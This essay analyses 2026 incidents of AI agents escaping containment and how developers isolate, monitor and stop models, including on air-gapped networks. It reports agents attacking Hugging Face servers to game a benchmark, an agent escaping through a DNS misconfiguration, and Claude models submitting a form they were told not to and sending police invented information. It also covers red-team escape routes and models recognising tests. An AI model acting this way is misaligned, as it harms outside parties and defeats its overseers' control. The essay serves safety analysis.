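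The agents were looking for answers to a test called ExploitGym. None of OpenAI's models had solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. Most agents already had the answer they needed but had misjudged how OpenAI would mark it, so the attack on Hugging Face did not improve their scores. An easy precaution would be to remove tasks that may be impossible, or to reward agents for reporting that they are stuck, so that fewer agents have a reason to test the boundary.

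### The incidents that followed

OpenAI's models also caused incidents at organisations testing them. On 28 July, the UK's AI Security Institute detected unusual data transfers during a cyber evaluation. It stopped the related tests, isolated the machines and contained the activity within about an hour of detection, according to OpenAI. The next day, the AI security company Irregular told OpenAI about an incident in its own tests.

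Anthropic disclosed cybersecurity incidents involving its Claude models on 30 July and 9 September. It described both as substantially more serious than a further set of cases it published in October.

On 20 September, one of OpenAI's research agents got limited internet access through a misconfigured DNS service, which translates website names into network addresses. The agent was doing a training task that involved searching for information, and it sent questions to an outside chatbot. Public accounts mention no damage. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) says that OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October, then added blocks at two independent layers.

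Anthropic's October cases were different because the models had permission to use the live web. What failed was often an instruction or a limit in a web tool. The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* reports that one model ran commands on a university's server after a scientific tool there returned an error. Another submitted an online form despite instructions to stop just before submitting it. A third sent the police a tip containing invented information, and their system flagged it as spam.

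Anthropic said these cases had minimal effects. On 9 October it restricted live internet access across its internal evaluations until it could show that its safeguards and monitoring were reliable. It dropped some public tests or moved them offline. In Anthropic's tests, its new blocking tools stopped all the reported cases, but this is weak evidence about future cases because the company already knew what to look for.

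### A stored copy of the web

OpenAI still wants its agents to learn to browse. On 23 October, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* described an "offline world", a large store of indexed web content that agents can search without connecting to a real website. Agents also get browsers, coding tools and applications to practise with. The company had built the offline world before the September incident, in which the research agent escaped from it.

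Three layers now keep the agents in. A sandbox limits each agent's permissions, a virtual machine separates its work from the underlying computer, and controls on the network and cloud services cut the whole cluster off from the internet. If one layer fails, the others should still contain the agents. The July agents had to get through only one shared service to reach the internet.

Before restarting training, OpenAI had teams of agents attack these defences. The agents found previously unknown software flaws, ways to escape from virtual machines, and ways for supposedly separate agents to communicate through shared hardware. The hardware channels resemble the sound and heat signals that researchers have used to get data out of air-gapped computers, except that here the sender and receiver are both inside the boundary. OpenAI fixed many of the flaws and added monitoring for agents that try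 to collaborate.

According to OpenAI's statement, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), the attacking agents found no route to the internet that they could "easily exploit while concealing their activity from our monitors". This leaves open the possibility of routes that were difficult to use or would have set off an alarm. OpenAI plans to keep attacking its own defences, which makes sense because thousands of researchers change the training environments, and a setting that was safe may become unsafe.

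### Why this is not an air gap

OpenAI's training computers are not air-gapped, because staff still send them jobs and read the results over a network. Software and network settings stop the agents from using the same equipment to reach the internet. The September incident was possible because one of those settings was wrong.

| | Training on the live web | OpenAI's offline training | Physical air gap |
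|---|---|---|---|
| What keeps an agent off other people's systems | Instructions and limits on its tools | Sandboxes, virtual machines, and network and cloud controls | The absence of a connection |
| What a wrong setting can do | Let the agent misuse a site it can already reach | Open a path to the internet | Open paths between machines inside |
| How a researcher changes an experiment | Remotely | Remotely | From inside the boundary |
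| How outside staff stop a job | By a network command | By a network command | By calling someone inside |

Many people thought the obvious remedy was to disconnect the models. The Greek outlet InfoCom cites an anonymous OpenAI security engineer who wrote on X in September that almost every one of their posts drew five to ten comments criticizing poor sandboxes or demanding that the models just be disconnected. The engineer replied that training needs many different resources and tools, and thought the comments showed that the public does not fully understand the conditions in which laboratories train and test models.

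Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune that separating AI data centres from the internet would mean moving research teams into them, in Iowa or elsewhere. He also questioned whether the gain in security would justify the burden for a company that did this alone.

Adler's objection applies to disconnecting the building, but many of the commenters wanted to disconnect only the models. OpenAI largely did that within about three months of the July attack, without moving its researchers to Iowa. His objection is therefore a serious argument against a physical air gap, but not a good one against offline training. A private network joining data centres to secure offices, as in the SL5 draft, would avoid some of the relocation but would still require separate offices and equipment.

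Supporters of a physical gap can reply that both of OpenAI's known escapes went through a connected service that its staff believed they had under control. In a building with no outside connection, a mistake in the DNS settings could not have opened a path to a chatbot. This is a strong argument that a gap would protect outsiders. But a gap would not have stopped agents from exchanging messages inside the building or taking over a research cluster there, and it would have made it harder for researchers to investigate from elsewhere.

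Acting alone is also less of a problem than it was when Adler spoke, because Anthropic restricted internet access two weeks before OpenAI published its account. But a company that isolates its models while its rivals do not still has a reason to end the isolation early. *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (News, 2026) reports that on 30 November, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman cited the competitive disadvantage of the September pause as a reason for common safety standards.

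### Monitoring agents that are already isolated

OpenAI could not reduce its monitoring by isolating its models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) describes three safeguards used together. Security measures limit what a model can reach, monitoring detects bad behaviour, and alignment, which means training the model to act as its developers intend, makes bad behaviour less likely.

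The monitoring starts with simple detectors that inspect the model's internal activity at every token it generates. They pass anything suspicious to more compute-intensive automated investigators, which examine the agent's actions, its written reasoning and the whole sequence of events. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. If a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects those teams to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

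This puts the burden of proof on the people who want to continue, which is sensible when an agent may be attacking somebody. But the two half-hours could delay the pause until an hour after the first sign. In July, agents took about three days to get from the internet to running code on Hugging Face's servers, so an hour would have been quick enough then, though it may not be for later models.

OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing used for the inference being monitored, although the amount varies widely between tasks. At that rate, a developer using 10,000 chips to generate model output would need about 2,000 more to monitor it. The percentage does not apply to the rest of training, such as updating the weights.

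False alarms also take up staff time. Suppose a developer runs a million agent tasks a day and one in 10,000 wrongly triggers the highest alert. If each of these 100 alarms takes one person half an hour to dismiss, the developer needs 50 hours of review a day, or six to seven people working eight-hour shifts. Tired reviewers may dismiss alarms too readily, and managers may be tempted to make the detectors less sensitive.

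The September incident tested the new arrangements. The monitor detected the agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but according to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the job. If the August rule covered this alert, the job should have been paused within about 50 minutes. Detection was still much faster than in July, when it took 11 days. One incident can't show how reliable the system is, particularly since missed incidents are harder to count than detected ones.

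### A stop button for research

On 9 November, OpenAI announced Control Room, a system that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction. According to *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026), each research job gets an identification number, and the software that runs the model checks with Control Room whether the job still has permission to continue. When a person or an automated monitor cancels that permission, the model stops producing output for that job. This can take up to 35 seconds because the software stores permissions briefly to handle the volume of requests.

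Control Room is in effect a very fast renewal timer. If the service breaks down, it refuses all requests, so an attacker who disables it stops the models instead of leaving them unrestricted. A false stop is much easier to accept here than at a water plant, because an interrupted training job can usually resume later.

OpenAI put the check in the software that generates output because researchers constantly change the code for individual experiments, and some of them might leave out a stop function. But the check wouldn't cover a model running outside this software. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* says the company continually looks for such models. Stopping the output also doesn't necessarily stop programs the agent has already started, so staff may still need to shut down the sandbox and block its traffic.

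Control Room shortens only the time between a decision and its effect. If most of the two and a half hours in September was spent deciding what to do, a faster stop button would have made little difference. OpenAI also requires every agent job in its research systems to have an approved safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the work is safe enough to run. This lets people make some of the decisions beforehand, when they are not under pressure. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, but accepts that making it as rigorous as its equivalents in aviation or nuclear power will be difficult.

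### Can one safeguard make up for the other?

Isolation and monitoring may fail together, because a more capable agent may be better at both finding a way out and disguising its actions. Suppose isolation stops 99 of every 100 escape attempts and monitoring catches nine in ten of the rest. If the two safeguards fail independently, one attempt in 1,000 succeeds unnoticed, but if they tend to fail together, the figure could be much higher. Testing them together, as OpenAI did when it counted routes that agents could use while hiding from the monitors, is therefore more informative than testing each alone.

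Monitoring also depends on what the model reveals. An agent that cheats is easier to catch if it writes down its plan. OpenAI has found that monitoring becomes harder as models become more capable, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Altman and Brockman therefore proposed that the first industry-wide limit on AI capabilities depend on whether developers can reliably monitor their models. They left open who would enforce it.

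Isolation makes monitoring easier because any contact with the internet from an offline cluster is a violation, whereas on the live web a monitor has to judge whether each of millions of visits is legitimate. OpenAI's system automatically stops the job when it detects such contact. Monitoring also finds mistakes in the isolation settings, as it did in September.

### What a model may not learn offline

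OpenAI says that training and most evaluation do not need the live internet. It acknowledges that access is useful for teaching models to browse, as IANS's *Rogue AI threat* notes. Nobody outside the company has shown how well models trained on stored pages perform compared with those trained on the live web.

A stored copy will have gaps. If it contains 98 per cent of the pages an agent tries to open, and a task requires 20 pages, the agent finds all of them only about 67 per cent of the time. Developers can choose tasks that the copy covers, but the model then gets less practice with broken links and unexpected pages. Prices, search results and login screens also change on real websites, and an agent may need to wait for a reply from a person. Developers can simulate some of these changes and delays, but only those they anticipate.

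This matters for safety as well as convenience, because an agent that has never practised on the kind of site where mistakes affect real people may handle one badly. Trainers can include a copy of a police tip form in the offline world and penalise the agent for submitting false information, but they can't do this for every form on the web.

### What offline tests may not reveal

An offline test protects outsiders from a model that behaves badly, but the model may behave differently once it is online. In July, agents reasoned about how OpenAI would grade their work and changed their plans accordingly. A capable model might similarly notice that the news in its offline environment is months old and conclude that it is in a test. If it behaves well for that reason, its good behavior is weak evidence of what it will do on the live internet.

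*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), which OpenAI published the day before it disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, describes limited internal use of a model built for long tasks. During that use, staff saw new kinds of failure that existing tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions, and then restored limited access.

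Under the plan in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, a model leaves isolation when employees start using it for ordinary work. It can then reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and internal systems. OpenAI calls this a major change in risk. Before the move, the company tests whether the model tries to get around restrictions, and replays records of past programming work to see how the model behaves. Afterwards, the company monitors everything the model generates, especially for attempts to send confidential data outside.

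The move still gives the model access to the live internet and the company's most sensitive systems at about the same time. A more cautious developer could first let the model read a few real websites whose owners have agreed to take part, then let it submit forms there, and connect it to internal systems only after it has behaved well for some weeks. This would take longer, but it would show how the model treats real websites before a mistake could also damage the developer's own code.

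OpenAI says it will keep frontier training offline until better safeguards "justify broader internet access". Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* points out that the company has not said what improvements would be enough. Months without an escape would by themselves be weak evidence that the safeguards are sufficient, because later models will be more capable than the ones trained during that period.

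## Overseeing AI on networks its developer cannot reach

OpenAI could stop its escaped agents because it ran the computers they were using. A developer loses that ability when a customer runs the model on its own isolated network. This benefits the customer, because the developer can neither read secret requests nor switch the model off. In 2026, Anthropic and the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, went to court in a dispute that depended partly on how much power a developer keeps over a model on such a network.

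### What the developer keeps

The table compares a developer's powers over a model on its own servers, on a customer's isolated network, and after publishing the weights for anyone to download.

| Power | Developer's own servers | Customer's isolated network | Downloadable weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train the model to refuse some requests | Yes | Yes, before delivery | Yes, but users can train the refusals away |
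| Watch for misuse | Yes | Only if the customer shares its records | No |
| Block a request as it arrives | Yes | Only through filters the customer agrees to run | Only through filters each user agrees to run |
| Correct or replace the model | At any time | When the customer accepts a new version | Old copies stay in use |
| Withdraw the model | Yes | Only if the customer deletes it | No |
| Stop the model at once | Yes | No, but staff inside can | No, and each user can stop only their own copy |

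Training is the safeguard that holds up best when a model is moved to an air-gapped network, because the refusals are part of the weights. A contract still applies there too, but the developer can't see whether the customer is following it.

One example is Claude Gov, the version of Anthropic's Claude models for US national security agencies. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), it has a monitor that gives prompts a risk score, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the monitor cannot block anything. Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The court called this a purely contractual limit, which Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing. Anthropic would probably have learned of a violation only if somebody had told the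 company.

To correct Claude Gov, Anthropic has to train a replacement model rather than patch the existing one. The Pentagon and its cloud providers then test the replacement before anyone uses it in operations.

### Weights that anyone can download

A developer cannot recall model weights once it has published them or a thief has copied them. Gomes (2026) points out in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that programs such as Ollama and LM Studio run compressed models on consumer hardware, out of reach of the monitoring that cloud services allow.

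Suppose 10,000 people download a model that turns out to be dangerous, and 99.9 per cent of them delete it when the developer asks. Ten copies remain, and any of the ten owners can publish the model again.

Users can also remove the model's refusals with a little more training. Gomes cites the UK's AI Security Institute, which found that a few dozen examples and a few minutes can be enough. In another experiment, researchers used OpenAI's paid service to weaken a model's safeguards with ten examples for less than $0.20. Closed models are therefore also vulnerable if customers are allowed to train them, but their developers can end the service.

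An army that fears a supplier could shut down its AI remotely can eliminate that risk by using a model with downloadable weights. The army's engineers can also train away any refusals they dislike. However, its enemies can download the same model.

Gomes argues that restricting these models may push people towards unsupervised use, and prefers to put controls in the chips that run them. The argument is reasonable for future models, but chip controls would do little about copies that already run on ordinary computers.

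A model on a classified network is easier to deal with than one on the open internet because the developer knows who has it and can ask that customer to delete the weights. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon remove Claude if it preferred another supplier.

### The Pentagon's fear and Anthropic's answer

In February 2026, Anthropic had models on the US government's classified networks. *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) lists intelligence analysis, modelling and simulation among their uses.

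The Pentagon had demanded the previous autumn that Anthropic allow all lawful uses of Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It thought Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law did not account for the surveillance AI makes possible. On 27 February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, formally designated the company a supply chain risk on 3 March.

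Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Anthropic, gave the reasons in a four-page memo. He wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and that the Pentagon would be operating a black box that might contain backdoors. The government said in a later filing that Anthropic might disable or change Claude if it felt somebody was crossing its "red lines", according to an AFP report in The News International.

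In its brief to the federal appeals court in Washington, Anthropic (2026) replied that once Claude is on a classified system, the company has "no technical means to disable, alter, or influence it". It also cannot see how anyone uses the model. Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) summarized this as Anthropic having no "kill switch". AIChief reports that an Anthropic executive described the system as "air-gapped" and run by a contractor. Claude may still serve many offices on that network, so the relevant gap is between the network and Anthropic.

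The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found it undisputed that Anthropic had no backdoor access. Anthropic had an obvious interest in describing itself as powerless, but the government offered no evidence of a backdoor and dropped the claim during the litigation.

The Pentagon's other concern, that a supplier might hide something in a model before delivering it, is harder to dismiss. If a supplier trained a model to misbehave on one prompt in a million, a customer that tried 10,000 random prompts would have about a 1 per cent chance of finding the fault. An air gap offers no protection against this, just as it offers none against a tampered software update, because the customer brings the model in deliberately. But any supplier's model carries this risk, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than other black-box AI.

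### Two courts and two answers

On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin of the California court ruled for Anthropic. She found that the law at issue, which covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system, did not apply to a company openly insisting on contract terms. She also found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it.

On 25 September, the appeals court upheld a separate designation under a different law by two votes to one. This law covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026). The majority held that training a model to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulation, whatever the supplier's motive. The judges accepted that the Pentagon could reasonably worry about a defence system that might "fail to engage", according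 to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. The dissenting judge thought Congress had meant to stop threats such as foreign sabotage, not an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its product.

Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the majority relied partly on Anthropic's theoretical ability to push updates. On the facts before Judge Lin, that ability was limited, because Anthropic can offer a new model but the Pentagon decides whether to test and install it.

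The appeal ruling could make oversight on isolated networks harder because it gives developers that want government contracts a reason to train fewer refusals into their models. Trained refusals are the only safeguard certain to come with the model, and the government can now use them to help justify excluding a supplier. The ruling allows, but does not require, the Pentagon to exclude such suppliers.

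Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case (Krumins and Ligon, 2026, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably agree to a rehearing, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

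### What each side stands to lose

A customer has good reasons to fear a remote stop. Soldiers who rely on a model during an operation could be killed if the supplier, or an enemy who has broken into the supplier, switches it off. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the Pentagon also feared loss of life if the model itself refused to cooperate. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026) defends the Pentagon more broadly, arguing that it faces operational uncertainty whenever a supplier of critical AI reserves control over lawful military uses. Thayer's organisation, the America First Policy Institute, is aligned with Trump.

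There was little evidence that Claude had failed the government. In 2025 it refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, but the agency was using the commercial version, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem. In the other incident, an Anthropic executive raised a question about Claude's use in a military operation, which Steptoe describes as a claim that the operation would violate Anthropic's terms. In the California case, it was undisputed that Amodei had told the Pentagon he had no objection.

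Michael said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders suggested the Pentagon could call them in real time to ask for an exception to one of the two restrictions. Anthropic denies seeking any approval role in operations. Accepting such an arrangement would have created a real problem for the Pentagon, because an officer with five minutes to decide might have spent that time trying to reach an executive in California.

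If Claude misreads an intelligence report on a network Anthropic cannot reach, Anthropic may never hear of it, because both the report and the mistake are secret. Anthropic could then sell a model with the same fault to other customers. It also can't tell whether a government is keeping a promise not to use the model for mass surveillance.

A developer could keep all its powers by running the model on its own servers and letting the customer connect to them. The customer would then depend on both the network link and the developer's goodwill, which an isolated network is supposed to avoid.

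OpenAI announced a Pentagon deal within hours of the department's break with Anthropic. In an internal memo published by The Information, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, dismissed the "safety layer" in that deal as "safety theater". His judgment is weak evidence of how good the safeguard is, because he was writing about a competitor that had just won the business. How well any such layer works depends mainly on who sees its alerts and who can turn it off.

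An easier compromise is to let a little information out. Claude Gov already produces risk scores, so the Pentagon could count the high ones each month and send Anthropic the total. Anthropic would learn that something had changed, but not what. Because a jump in the total might also reveal that an operation was about to begin, the Pentagon could send each figure several months late.

### Could anyone rescue an isolated facility?

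Suppose a government runs a very capable model at an isolated site, and the model begins to cause serious harm. If the operators notice and want to stop it, they can turn off the machines, and isolation hardly matters. The difficulty arises when they can't or won't. For the site to be beyond rescue, all of the following have to be true:

1. Everyone inside who could stop the model fails to do so.
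2. People outside do not find out in time, or have no way to act if they do.
3. The harm reaches people outside the site.

The operators might fail because the model has deceived them, which could happen if they judge its behaviour only from its own reports and from logs it can alter. They might also be acting under threat, or causing the harm themselves, for example by using the model to spy on political opponents. A large staff helps against deception, since one sceptical person may be enough to raise the alarm. It helps less when everybody answers to the same commander, who can order them to continue.

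Outsiders may then be slow to learn of the problem. Hugging Face disclosed the July attack before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible, but a victim on a classified network is less likely to be free to speak. If the site has no outward data diode or similar link, outsiders also have no readings to check.

Isolation can contain the harm when the danger is that a model will attack computers over a network, as OpenAI's agents did, but not when people act on the model's output or take it elsewhere. According to ASIS International's *Anthropic Refusal*, the Pentagon uses Claude for operational planning, and a bad plan can kill people even if no network traffic leaves the isolated system. A model that does AI research might write flawed code for its successor, which staff then take to another site. If the operators themselves are at fault, they will take out whatever they wanted the model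 to produce.

The other reply is that somebody can cut the power. A site that trains models and draws 100 megawatts can't hide that demand or easily replace the supply, so the electricity company can stop it within minutes. If the site has generators and two days of fuel, that takes two days longer. It is much harder to cut off power to a finished model. If the model runs on one server that draws 10 kilowatts, about as much as four electric kettles, an ordinary building or a small generator can power it.

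Cutting the power also requires someone with the authority to order it. An electricity company is unlikely to switch off a military base because an AI developer is worried. The order would have to come from elsewhere in the government, and whoever gives it would need reliable information from inside the base. A power cut also stops the monitoring equipment and may erase evidence held only in memory.

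These replies considerably weaken the argument when it is applied to large training sites whose work other people check before using it, but much less when it is applied to a small site with a finished model and a loyal staff. Even there, the argument supports intervention by someone outside the site, not necessarily by the developer. An inspector from another part of the same government could intervene, unless the whole government is at fault.

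### Stopping the model before the harm is done

An order to stop is useful only if it takes effect before the harm is complete. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham et al., 2026) defines loss of control as a state in which people can no longer reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt an AI system's changes in time to prevent serious harm. The study concerns AI agents that write code at an AI developer, but the same definition works for an isolated network.

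To prevent harm, overseers must notice a problem, decide what to do and have the decision take effect before the harm is done. In an invented example, outside overseers receive the site's logs by courier once a week and have to travel there to stop the model.

| Step | Staff inside | Overseers outside |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the problem | 15 minutes | 3½ days on average |
| Decide to stop the model | 30 minutes | 1 day |
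| Make it stop | 5 minutes | 4 hours |
| Total | 50 minutes | 4 days 16 hours |

Outside oversight of an air-gapped AI is better suited to slow misuse by the operators than to a sudden failure of the model. Overseers who arrive in the first week can prevent most of a harm that builds up over months, as unlawful surveillance usually would, but only the staff inside can prevent one that takes two hours. Outside oversight also matters more in cases of misuse, because the operators are then least likely to stop the model themselves.

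Even 50 minutes may be too long, since Carlucci and colleagues question whether monitoring with a 30-minute delay is adequate, given how fast AI agents act. An agent that changes one file every ten seconds makes 180 changes in half an hour, and a reviewer who needs five minutes for each would take 15 hours to check them. An owner can often fix this more easily by slowing the agent than by speeding up review. For instance, the system could hold risky changes for an hour before applying them. An army that bought AI to make decisions faster will not want this delay everywhere, but it could use it for planning and analysis.

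Somebody also needs clear authority to stop the system. Carlucci and colleagues used public documents to reconstruct how a typical AI developer controls its agents. They found a named authority that could temporarily widen an agent's use, but none that could narrow it. Developers may have settled this privately. Such a gap is more dangerous on an isolated network, because outsiders can't step in while the staff work out who is in charge.

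Dependence on the model can also delay a stop. In early March, the Pentagon gave its departments 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, although it claimed to fear that Anthropic would sabotage them. Claude could have been switched off quickly, but ASIS International cites a Defense One estimate that removal would take at least three months, because operators would have to reconfigure their data and check that any replacement worked as expected. A customer can make it easier to decide to stop a model by keeping a second, already tested one on the same network, preferably from another developer.

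### Licences that chips check offline

A developer that cannot send a stop command could deliver a model that needs regular permission to run. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes putting each AI chip in a sealed enclosure with a second processor that can inspect everything going in and out. This processor could prevent certain jobs from running without a valid licence. It could also require a software update at fixed intervals, such as every three months, and block the chip if none arrived.

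Such a check would be a renewal timer built into the chip, so it could work behind an air gap if staff carried in each signed licence on a disc. If each licence lasted three months and was renewed on its last day, a withdrawn model would keep running for a month and a half on average. The check is therefore more useful when an operator breaks its contract or the developer discovers a serious flaw in a model than when a model is causing harm every minute.

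The same hardware could keep weights encrypted so that only particular chips can run them. A stolen copy would not run on other chips, and the developer could withdraw the model by letting the licences on the authorised chips expire. This would restore most of the control a developer loses when its model is installed on a customer's network.

However, the customer has the chips in its own building and may be a state with excellent laboratories. Petrie and colleagues want the enclosure to erase its keys if anyone tampers with it, and accept that it must resist attackers this capable. They are confident that some version is feasible, but warn that early ones may have to compromise on security. The scheme is still a proposal, though some of its parts exist, including AI chips that encrypt data in hardware. Chips already in use have no such enclosure and will keep working without a licence.

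### The case against a kill switch

Selling chips that stop on command is dangerous. Anyone who steals the key for sending the command can shut down every customer's chips at once, including those used by hospitals and power companies. Buyers in other countries also have to trust that the seller's government will never ask for the key. An air gap would block a command sent over the internet, but not one hidden in a software update that staff carry in.

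An expiring licence is safer in this respect. A thief who steals the signing key can issue false licences to keep chips running, but can't stop chips early without blocking real licences, which is difficult at a thousand sites that receive them by hand. The weak point is the office that issues the licences, because every site stops if it is out of action for longer than they last. Petrie and colleagues also design the tamper response so that nobody can trigger it remotely.

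But the licence would give the developer a slow form of the power that the Pentagon said it feared, so it does not settle the argument between the Pentagon and Anthropic. Petrie and colleagues let the parties choose who sets the rules, from the chip's owner to a group of states. They also describe the opposite arrangement, in which the hardware guarantees a customer irrevocable access to a model. This would protect the customer from being cut off, but the developer could never withdraw a faulty model.

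A government might accept licences issued by one of its own bodies outside the military chain of command, such as an inspectorate. The military would not have to trust a company, and a deceived or coerced unit could not keep the model running indefinitely. The developer would still have to persuade the inspectorate that something was wrong.

### Evaluators inside the boundary

Independent evaluators could work at the site, with permission to see how people use the model and report to someone the operators don't control. Unlike a chip, they can ask questions and notice that a colleague seems frightened. They can also raise the alarm within minutes, as long as the rules allow them to stop the model as well as report on it.

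The arrangements in the Anthropic case fall well short of this. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new Claude model before using it, while Anthropic only responds to their feedback and requests. A developer can get security clearances. The Pentagon gave Anthropic Top Secret clearances, though the vetting took 18 months. A developer that wants evaluators at a new site should therefore apply for clearances long before it delivers the model.

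Evaluators can't read every prompt. Suppose users send 100,000 prompts a day, ten of which involve serious misuse, and an evaluator reads 100 at random. The chance of seeing any of the ten is about 1 per cent a day. If a monitor places all ten among the 1,000 most suspicious prompts, and the evaluator reads 100 of those at random, the chance rises to about 65 per cent. Showing evaluators the risk scores that Claude Gov already records would therefore help much more than hiring a few more evaluators. Operators who are at fault might tamper with the scores, so the evaluator should still read some prompts at random from the full set.

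Evaluators can also fail in the same ways as operators. A model that deceives the staff may deceive the evaluators too, and after a year of working alongside the staff, evaluators may be reluctant to accuse anyone. If they do find a problem, secrecy laws may prevent them from telling the developer or the public, and the operators may remove them from the site.

An evaluator's signature could be a condition for renewing the model's licence, so that expelling the evaluator would eventually stop the model. Requiring signatures from two evaluators with different employers would make threats and bribes less effective. The special chips don't exist yet, but a government could begin with a paper version, in which an official outside the site orders the power to be shut off if a month passes without the signed report arriving.
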